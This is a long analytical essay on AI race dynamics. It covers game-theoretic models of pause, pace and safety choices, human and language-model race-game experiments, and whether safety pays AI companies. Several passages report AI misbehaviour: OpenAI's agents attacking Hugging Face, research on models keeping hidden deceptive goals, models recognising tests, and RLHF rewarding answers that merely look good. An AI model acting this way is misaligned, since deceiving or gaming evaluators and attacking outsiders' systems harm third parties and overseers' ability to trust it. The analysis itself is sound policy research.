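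The fear of being left behind also raises the trust that a pause requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable, because falling months behind could mean being left behind permanently. The LessWrong post correctly replies that p* doesn't depend on how bad losing is, since a developer whose rival has paused can't lose. But the required trust does depend on it. In the example, it rises from 44% to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good.

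### Choosing a pace

Developers rarely face a choice between building AI and stopping altogether. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, 2025) assumes that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI, and that each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

In their model the country that finishes first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of finishing first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has only a chance x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore brings an extra gain of

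(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If the gain from accelerating is greater than the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, both countries keeping to the baseline is an equilibrium, but so is both accelerating. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 30%, the gain is 16, so a shared cost of 10 won't keep the countries from accelerating, but a shared cost of 30 can.

The shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so it doesn't affect a country's choice when its rival is already accelerating, just as D cancels out in Tan's model. But the RAND researchers also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country can then keep to the baseline as long as the other does, and accelerate permanently if the other ever departs from it.

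This makes restraint much easier. A country that cheats gains an advantage for one round before its rival accelerates too, and its cheating makes the eventual loss c certain. If both paces are equally profitable in the meantime, the RAND formula supports restraint whenever c is greater than 16 times the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a 10% chance per round, c has to exceed only 1.6, but with a 50% chance it has to exceed 8. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest when AGI is close, which is when the danger is greatest. The threat also works only if each country can see that the other has accelerated, and Abraham and colleagues treat some means of verification as a condition for any cooperation.

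### When restraint makes the developer safer

In Tan's model, a follower gains no extra safety by waiting. This depends on assumptions about both the technology and the rival.

The LessWrong game assumes that the first system determines the whole outcome. If each system instead has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk when both developers build is 36%. With V = 10 and D = 90 again, a developer whose rival builds has an expected loss of 32.4 if it also builds and 26 if it pauses. In this version, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does when p is above V/D, or about 11%, so the survival argument works as well as it did for a lone developer.

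A shared risk may not deter developers from racing, even when each one that races adds to it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines whether pressing the button on recursive self-improvement is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two parties gains 1 by pressing, and every press causes both of them 3/4 in expected harm. Pressing leaves a party 1/4 better off whatever the other does, but if both press, each ends up with −1/2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is instead 3/2 and a second press adds nothing to it, the result is a stag hunt, which Conitzer compares to a flammable house.

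Waiting can also give developers more time for safety work. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on research, but he compares the leader and the follower at the same moment, so his comparison leaves out the benefit of extra time. In the case where V = 5, I = 1 and D = 100, which is well inside the suicide region, deploying now is worth −6.5. Suppose that another year of research would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and that one of the two developers, with equal chances, would then deploy. If both wait, each can expect about −3.1. If the rival deploys during the year, the one who waited can expect −10. Waiting is the better choice if the chance that the rival deploys during the year is below about 49%.

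Tan similarly accepts that a developer that can verify its rival is far from deployment can ignore the preemption threshold and return to the survival threshold. He adds that good monitoring could also set off a final sprint, because a developer that sees its rival about to finish may launch an unsafe system first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single moment of deployment with a continuing choice of speed. Two firms can race, pause or choose any pace in between, and each can observe and respond to the other's choices. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. In this model, the leader's restraint does lower the danger to itself, because the follower may keep racing but adds nothing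 to the risk until it catches up.

They find that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't. In a middle range, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high enough, firms that care only about profit can keep to a safe pace, and racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research helps, but it doesn't rule out a race even if it advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

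Restraint is harder when firms learn of each other's progress after a delay. A firm that can develop a system internally and reveal it later can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This matters in practice because AI companies often use models internally before they release them.

The model gives more hopeful results than Tan's, largely because neither firm can permanently shut the other out. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. This setup is closer to today's market, in which several companies sell competing AI models. If one system could give its owner lasting control over everyone else, Tan's model would be the better guide.

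### People racing and reasons to race

Katja Grace made the general case against the arms race comparison in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, May 2023). Somebody can win an ordinary arms race, she argues, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself, so hurrying can be a mistake. Whether it is depends on factors such as how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. The models above differ on roughly these assumptions.

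She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, and that Bob might sprint anyway. His reasoning is an example of the saviour premium with a high k. In this analogy, each sprinter adds to the danger, which is the assumption under which restraint helps most. If all the danger came from whoever sprinted first, as in Tan's model, standing still while Bob ran would protect nobody.

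Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI companies can be racing without having good reason to, just as chess champions can play hard in a tournament that only gives prizes for checkers. She also compares the companies to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates so that their enemies won't have a better one, without knowing whether it is full of treasure or soldiers.

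Grace's distinction also matters for how people talk about AI, because k is a belief about other people. If each developer assumes the others are committed to winning, each has a reason to build even if all of them would accept a pause. Partly for this reason, Grace objects to the word "race", which she thinks becomes an excuse for not trying to coordinate. But her argument can't show that any particular developer has misjudged its rivals, and one that correctly expects a competitor to deploy within months has a real reason to hurry.

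### What survives of the survival argument

Developers' own estimates suggest that the decision to pause depends heavily on trust. A founder might put the risk at 10% and value winning at two extra years out of 40, so that V/D is 0.05. He would stay in a pause if he thought there was at least a 45% chance that his rival would too. If winning were worth ten extra years, he would build even if he were certain that the rival had stopped. If he valued winning at ten years but put the risk at 25%, he would pause only if he were at least 75% sure that his rival would too.

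Developers can reach those levels of trust during a working pause, because each can see that the others have stopped, and one that breaks the pause exposes itself to a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. Above p*, fear of death is enough to sustain the pause. The LessWrong post argues that a treaty would then need no enforcement, strictly speaking, only a way for each side to be sure that the other is complying. That is too optimistic if one of the parties hopes AI will let them live for a thousand years, or doesn't believe the danger is real.

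Fear of death can't start a pause in a race where the first system decides everything and each developer expects the others to go on. A developer that stops alone gives up the prize without becoming any safer. More alarming evidence about the catastrophe, D, doesn't change this, because D is the same whether or not that developer stops, so it cancels out of the comparison. Developers might stop together if they all expected each other to stop, but the wish to survive doesn't create that expectation.

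Anthropic announced its six-week delay without an agreement that bound its rivals, which seems to contradict this. But a short delay gives up much less than dropping out of the race, and Amodei believes one careful company can change how the others behave. In the terms of these models, he is betting that Anthropic's restraint lowers k. If OpenAI and Google carry on at the same speed, Anthropic will have lost part of its lead and gained little protection from their systems.

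## How the number of rivals and the prize change the risk taken

Models of a two-player race mostly treat the chance of catastrophe as a fixed number. In practice, developers partly choose that number by deciding how long to test a system and how much freedom to give it. The race also has more than two players, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train very capable systems. Whether a sixth company would make the other five more careless depends on whose carelessness causes the catastrophe.

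### When the winner's caution sets the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Only the winner's system matters, and it works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

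A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill counts. At µ = 1, the gap between the best and worst possible teams equals the head start a team gets from dropping every precaution.

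Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. Its own system also becomes more dangerous by ε, but that only matters if the team wins. The teams stop cutting when the gain, se/µ, equals the cost, 1/n, which gives

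s = µ/(en),

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With µ = 1 and e = 1, that chance is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A team with nine rivals will probably lose, so its own cuts to safety will probably never hurt it, but they improve its chances of winning just as much as they would against one rival. Halving the enmity, e, to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A promise to share the winnings, as in a windfall clause, would work by lowering e.

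Knowing more usually makes the teams less careful. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, there is no risk if neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it. If both teams know each other's skill, the risk is 42%. The stronger team then always wins, but it is only as safe as it can be without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to try to overtake it by cutting safety. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by being Δ less safe than the leader, which isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

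Information helps firms show restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can respond when a rival speeds up. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can only use what they know to work out how much safety to give up.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk in this model. When each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is a skilled team that had no need to take risks. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. But Armstrong and colleagues think that merging teams is generally the most useful way to change the number of teams.

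One of the teams always builds the AI in this model, so the model can't show whether the teams would have preferred that nobody did. The teams consider a disaster much worse than losing only when e is small.

### When the least careful player sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a case in which every developer releases a system and any of them could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a looser system is both stronger and more dangerous. The catastrophe happens if any player exceeds an unknown level of looseness, so the loosest system determines the risk.

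If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player with looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players. The exponent α sets how much a stronger system raises a player's chance of winning. When α is near zero, all players have about the same chance, and when it is very large, the player with the strongest system nearly always wins.

In any equilibrium where the players don't choose at random, they are all equally loose. A player who is stricter than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer (the cancellation effect), so it loosens its restrictions to match. How loose they all are depends only on the keenest player, the one with the highest ratio of prize to loss from a catastrophe, v = V/D.

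Polborn cites the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, first thought it would be better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to run any chance of ending humanity, which amounts to a v of zero. He later accepted a limit of about three in a million, and the work continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower. In Polborn's model, Compton's first view would have made no difference against a German programme with a higher v, because he would have had to match it or lose.

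The number of players matters because of what a player gains by being slightly looser than the rest. When everybody is equally loose, each player wins with probability 1/N and loses with probability (N − 1)/N. Multiplying the two gives

(N − 1)/N²,

and a player who becomes 1% looser raises its chance of winning by about α times this many percentage points. The factor is 0.25 for two rivals, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Two equal rivals are in a coin toss, where a small edge is most likely to change the result. Against nine others, a small edge rarely decides anything. With α = 3, being 1% looser adds 0.75 points to a player's chance against one rival and 0.27 points against nine.

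The cost to the player hardly changes, because a catastrophe kills it however many others there are. More rivals therefore make each player more careful. If the danger rises in a straight line with looseness, the risk in the best equilibrium is

1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × (1 + v/N)/(αv)),

unless the technology is incapable of being that dangerous. The table compares this with *Racing to the Precipice*, using µ = 1, e = 1 and teams that know nothing about anyone's skill. The last two columns use v = 0.1, so the keenest player fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win.

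| Developers | Risk when only the winner's system matters | (N − 1)/N² | Risk when the loosest system matters, α = 3 | Risk when the loosest system matters, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.16 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A lone developer takes no risk in either model because, with no rival to beat, it gains nothing by being careless. This is more optimistic than the break-even rule, under which a lone founder might gamble to live longer. In both models, adding a second developer causes most of the increase in risk, and the models disagree only about the effect of adding more.

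With two players, each one in the last column has an expected payoff of −0.39, where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. If both had kept to completely safe systems, each would have expected +0.05. If α is high enough, everyone drops all restrictions even when the prize is trivial. Everyone dropping all restrictions is an equilibrium whatever α is, but the table's figures assume that the players settle on the best equilibrium available, which Polborn thinks they would do if they moved in turn.

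His result that two rivals are the most dangerous number depends on two conditions. First, the prize can't be worth more to the keenest player than avoiding the catastrophe. If it is, as it would be for a founder with Bostrom's hopes of living for 1,400 years (v = 34), the formula gives the highest risk at seven rivals. Second, the keenest player must stay the same as rivals are added. If a third player with a v of 0.2 joins two players whose v is 0.1, with α = 3, the risk rises from 6.7% to 11.1%.

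### When firms divide a fixed pool of resources

A year later Polborn co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. It studies firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic but delays AGI.

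Here the balance between the two kinds of spending determines the risk. When more firms divide the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, firms cut safety so much that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda attributed this to the cancellation effect in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. The result closely resembles Tan's suicide region, except that Tan's rivals start with a given risk, while these firms create the risk by cutting safety.

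The effect of extra resources on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they can also spend more on safety, and raises it when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Tan about what one company can do. If a firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. A firm that only claimed to be slowing down would leave its rivals with the same reason to hurry. Anthropic's six-week delay is only a weak test of this, because its smaller research runs continue largely out of its rivals' sight. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect, and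 Dziuda also suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Firms in this position may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest.

### Why the models disagree about numbers

In Polborn's 2025 model, every player has a system in use at the end, so a player that loosens its restrictions endangers itself whether it wins or loses. An extra rival therefore reduces the gain from loosening restrictions but leaves most of the danger.

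In a race to be first, a firm that finishes second never finds out whether its own system was safe. It suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each extra rival makes winning less likely. *Racing to the Precipice* shows this most clearly, in its 1/n term. The 2026 paper adds a fixed pool of money, so a new firm divides the existing money without bringing any more for safety. Polborn's earlier model has no such pool, and a player who shows restraint gives up only strength.

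These assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about mergers. In the table, going from five developers to two lowers the risk from 80% to 50% when only the winner matters, but raises it from 4.5% to 6.7% when the loosest system matters and α is 3. Today's market is closer to the second case, but a contest for lasting control would be closer to the first, so a merger policy based on today's market could be wrong for the last few months before superintelligence.

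Competition may also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that an advantage to moving first can cause a race to the bottom, which is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But firms may also delay so that they can learn from what goes wrong when a rival experiments. Waiting for this reason makes sense only if the accident is survivable, because nobody can learn from one that kills everyone.

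### When developers judge the danger differently

In Polborn's 2025 model, the players differ in how much they want to win but agree on how dangerous a given system is. If developers must judge the danger for themselves, having more of them also makes it more likely that at least one will get it wrong.

Suppose five developers can each build a system that is in fact unsafe, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With two developers it would be 36%, and with ten it would be 89%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It occurs when any member of a group can act alone, even if the members are not competing and have nothing to gain.

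The curse is weaker if the developers make the same mistakes. If they all rely on the same safety test, they are all wrong when it fails, and the chance that somebody goes ahead stays near 20%. Independent judgement is usually good, but here it increases the chance that one of them acts.

Requiring at least three of the five developers to agree before anyone builds would lower the chance that a dangerous system is built from 67% to about 6%. The rule would also block more safe systems. If each developer also has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe system to be dangerous, then without the rule a safe system goes unbuilt only when all five make that mistake, about once in 3,000 cases. With the rule, it goes unbuilt about 6% of the time. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a delayed cure will accept that tradeoff.

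### People and language models in a race game

Researchers can't experiment on real AI companies, but they can see how people behave in a similar game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited about 340 people online and paired them as rival companies. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared those results with how seven language models played the same game. The models and the people never played each other.

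In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development for their companies at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, while Unsafe moves it one and a half steps and earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a one in five chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, or 50 in a tie. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

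In a nine-round race where the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead with only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, while its rival gets 8.6. If both always play Unsafe, they tie and can expect about 7 points each.

People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who liked gambling more would play Unsafe more often. They found neither effect. The rival's last move best predicted an Unsafe move. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80%.

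The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to play Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't show cause and effect.

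The language models differed from one another much more than the average suggests. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17% of the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%. Three Gemini models chose it in 73% to 83%. Each model kept to a narrow style of play, while people used nearly every style.

These percentages probably don't reflect anything like a strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. Telling a model in its instructions that it liked or disliked risk changed its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither rate rose or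 fell steadily with the number of rivals. The payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so the result couldn't settle the disagreement between the theoretical models in any case.

The game differs most from the AI race people worry about in that the risk falls on the winner alone. A loser keeps its earnings no matter how reckless it was or whether the winner suffers a setback. The experiment therefore shows how people gamble with their own prize when a rival is gaining on them, which is closer to the position of a company risking a ruinous product recall. It can't show whether fear of dying along with their rivals would hold them back.

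Han and colleagues have also used evolutionary models, in which a population of players gradually copies the strategies that earn the most, to study how incentives and regulation change the amount of unsafe behaviour in AI races. A version for this game includes players who always choose Safe, players who always choose Unsafe, and two kinds of player who copy the rival's last move. When players copy success strongly, the model predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. People's choices changed much less sharply. The version that fits those choices best has players who copy success only weakly and often switch strategy at random, so it explains the general pattern better than it explains individual decisions.

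### What such models cannot show

None of these models estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe. The 50% and the 6.7% in the table come from values of µ, e, α and v that nobody has measured, so only the direction in which they move is informative. Even the direction depends on how the race works. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts from a simple model in which two players divide equal resources between safety and capabilities, and argues that unrealistic assumptions drive that model's pessimistic result. The result of Polborn's model similarly depends on α. Restraint can survive if a slightly stronger system wins only slightly more customers, but it collapses if that system wins almost everything.

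Rivals are also hard to count. A company two years behind the leaders may have little effect on how they behave, and two teams inside one company may compete with each other. The models treat each developer as a single person, but Anthropic has founders, shareholders and employees who would not all choose the same value for v.

They also assume that a safer system is always slower or weaker. But a bank choosing between two AI systems might pay more for the one less likely to leak its customers' data, so that system's developer would earn something from its caution even while racing.

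## When safety pays a company and when it does not

A bank that buys an AI system wants it to follow instructions, protect customers' data and get the figures right. A developer that wants the bank's business has to build a system that does these things, whatever the developer believes about extinction. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster.

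The argument that safety pays is hopeful because it applies even to a developer in a race. But customers pay only for the safety they notice, and caution can cost a company a lot of money.

### What customers notice

In the first half of 2026, the technology consultancy Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI software. According to its *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% of organisations named reliability and hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible) as a top difficulty in adopting the technology, and 53% named privacy and security. Buyers run into all of these problems themselves. The survey counted worries rather than purchases, so it can't show how much more anyone would pay for a safer product.

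Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of how customers react to a disappointing model. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investors' page, so quarterly growth slowed from about 147% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to users' dislike of three successive Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer describes going back to an older Claude model within weeks because the new one had stopped following instructions. Growth that fast was bound to slow anyway, but people who use a model every day clearly notice when it stops doing as they ask.

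Customers also want a supplier they can depend on, which isn't always the same as a safe one. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had lost its confidence, and he was back five days later after pressure from investors and staff. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that businesses that relied entirely on OpenAI's model began to look for a second supplier, and that Anthropic was ready for them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's own investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, the weekend after the firing, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits, so that they could resist commercial pressure. The board didn't say it was acting over a dangerous model, but a board that wanted to stop one would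 need the same power to act suddenly, and that power frightened customers.

Some customers want fewer safeguards. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove some of its guardrails, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic also got nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Customers that large can press a developer to be either more or less careful.

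### Sales after an incident

Developers that have serious incidents do not always lose business, so the market does not reliably punish dangerous behaviour. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic's revenue still rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier.

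OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By October, OpenAI was telling investors that its growth had sped up since the launch of Astra and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. These claims are weak evidence about the effect of the attack, because OpenAI wanted those investors' money, it had cut some of its prices, and nobody knows what its sales would have been without the attack. Still, growth would probably not have sped up if customers had left in large numbers.

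In both cases, the main victims were outsiders. A company that pays for Claude or ChatGPT loses nothing when an agent breaks into somebody else's servers, so it has little reason to switch. It has much more reason to switch when a model deletes the company's own files or leaks its data.

Unsafe AI can still hurt the company that develops it. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify it at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

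Spreading the damage this way weakens each company's incentive to prevent it. Suppose an accident would cost five equal companies $10 billion in all, or $2 billion each, and one of them could prevent it by spending $3 billion. The precaution would save the industry a net $7 billion, but the company that paid for it would be $1 billion worse off. Each company would therefore prefer that another one pay.

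### What caution costs

Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short delay can use up much of a company's lead. A six-week wait halves a three-month lead. Anthropic held back Mythos, a powerful model that can find security flaws in software, from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that this used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

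Anthropic's spending commitments make it harder for the company to delay new models. It has agreed to buy about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, and it can't cancel most of that. The average of $47.5 billion a year is more than the $35 billion it earned in the 12 months to September, but less than the $68 billion a year implied by its latest quarter. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that slower growth could leave the company short of cash, because customers mostly pay for what they use while many of these costs are fixed. A developer with such commitments needs better models to sell, even if it would have preferred to wait.

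Safety researchers also compete with other teams for computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work, and about 12% of the part that AI directed, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic adds that computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people's expertise. When it delayed its next model in November, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related teams and began to move more than 100 others, according to UA.News (100 people are about 2% of its staff).

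Anthropic has also turned down money. Amodei's examples are the dispute with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and very strict filters on questions about biology. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

Some companies can afford caution more easily than others. If the law required every leading developer to submit to government tests and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, a company that had just raised $81 billion could bear the expense more easily than a challenger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slowing development would greatly benefit established companies such as Anthropic. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight,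 whereas the argument about AI is public. Either way, a company that profits from a safety rule has a reason to keep supporting it, which could make the rule last longer.

### Who pays for technical safety work

Safety research covers several kinds of work, and only some of it produces anything a customer would buy.

| Work | Aim | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Training on instructions and preferences | Make a model do what its user wants | Customers, through the price of the product |
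| Filters and monitoring | Block or detect misuse | The company, to avoid scandal, though filters also lose it some sales |
| Evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release | The company, for faults that users would soon find; governments and donors for the rest |
| Interpretability | Look inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers | Customers who must explain decisions; few buyers for detecting hidden aims |
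| Safety cases | Set out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use | The company, when a regulator or large buyer demands one |
| Research on deception | Find out whether training can remove concealed aims | Companies worried about future systems, governments and donors |
| Non-agentic systems | Answer questions without pursuing goals in the world | Mostly governments and donors |

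The first row describes the most profitable safety work, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, engineers use the ratings to build a second model that predicts what people will like, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. This makes a chatbot polite and useful, but it also teaches the chatbot to produce whatever looks good to the person judging it. That may not be enough once models can do things that people can't check.

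In 2023, Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic set out to make a version of Claude with two goals, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. The user would know about an ordinary goal, such as giving helpful answers, but not about a second goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned that the deception might disappear because deceiving people is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did, they might not have tried hard enough to create it. Customers don't want a deceptive chatbot, so Anthropic would benefit from finding a way to remove deception, but its rivals could use the method too. A company that pays for such research therefore bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit.

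Companies have a mixed commercial incentive to invest in evaluations and interpretability, because the same tools can both protect sales and reduce existential risk. A test that catches a model inventing legal cases protects sales much more than a test for whether a model would resist being switched off, which is also harder to design. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic told investors its models may recognise when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Companies have a stronger commercial reason to pass a test than to check whether the result is reliable.

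Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power, where the operator has to argue that a plant is safe before running it. AI companies have less reason to write a demanding one if nobody can refuse them permission. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposed a more radical change in 2025. He wants researchers to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and wouldn't act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, or to check an AI agent's proposed actions and block any that were too likely to cause harm.

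Customers increasingly pay for AI systems that act. Demand for Claude Code, which writes and runs software, has driven much of Anthropic's growth. A developer that sold only systems that answer questions would leave that market to its rivals. Bengio's idea has better prospects as a check on agents, since a company that sells agents wants to prevent them from embarrassing it. But the check would then be added to the risky product, and customers might turn it off if it was slow or blocked too much.

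### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can spread good practice as well as undermine it, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". In November 2026 he wrote that a company shows that responsible practices are possible while "using market-like forces to induce them in the rest of the industry". Other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and good practices attract employees whom rivals also want to hire. The term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe kind.

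Amodei's main evidence is that rivals take an interest in a practice he calls X once recruits have cited it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks people underestimate the pressure in the other direction.

Recruitment plausibly matters this much. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and earned about $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, so losing a few key researchers to a competitor could be very expensive. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

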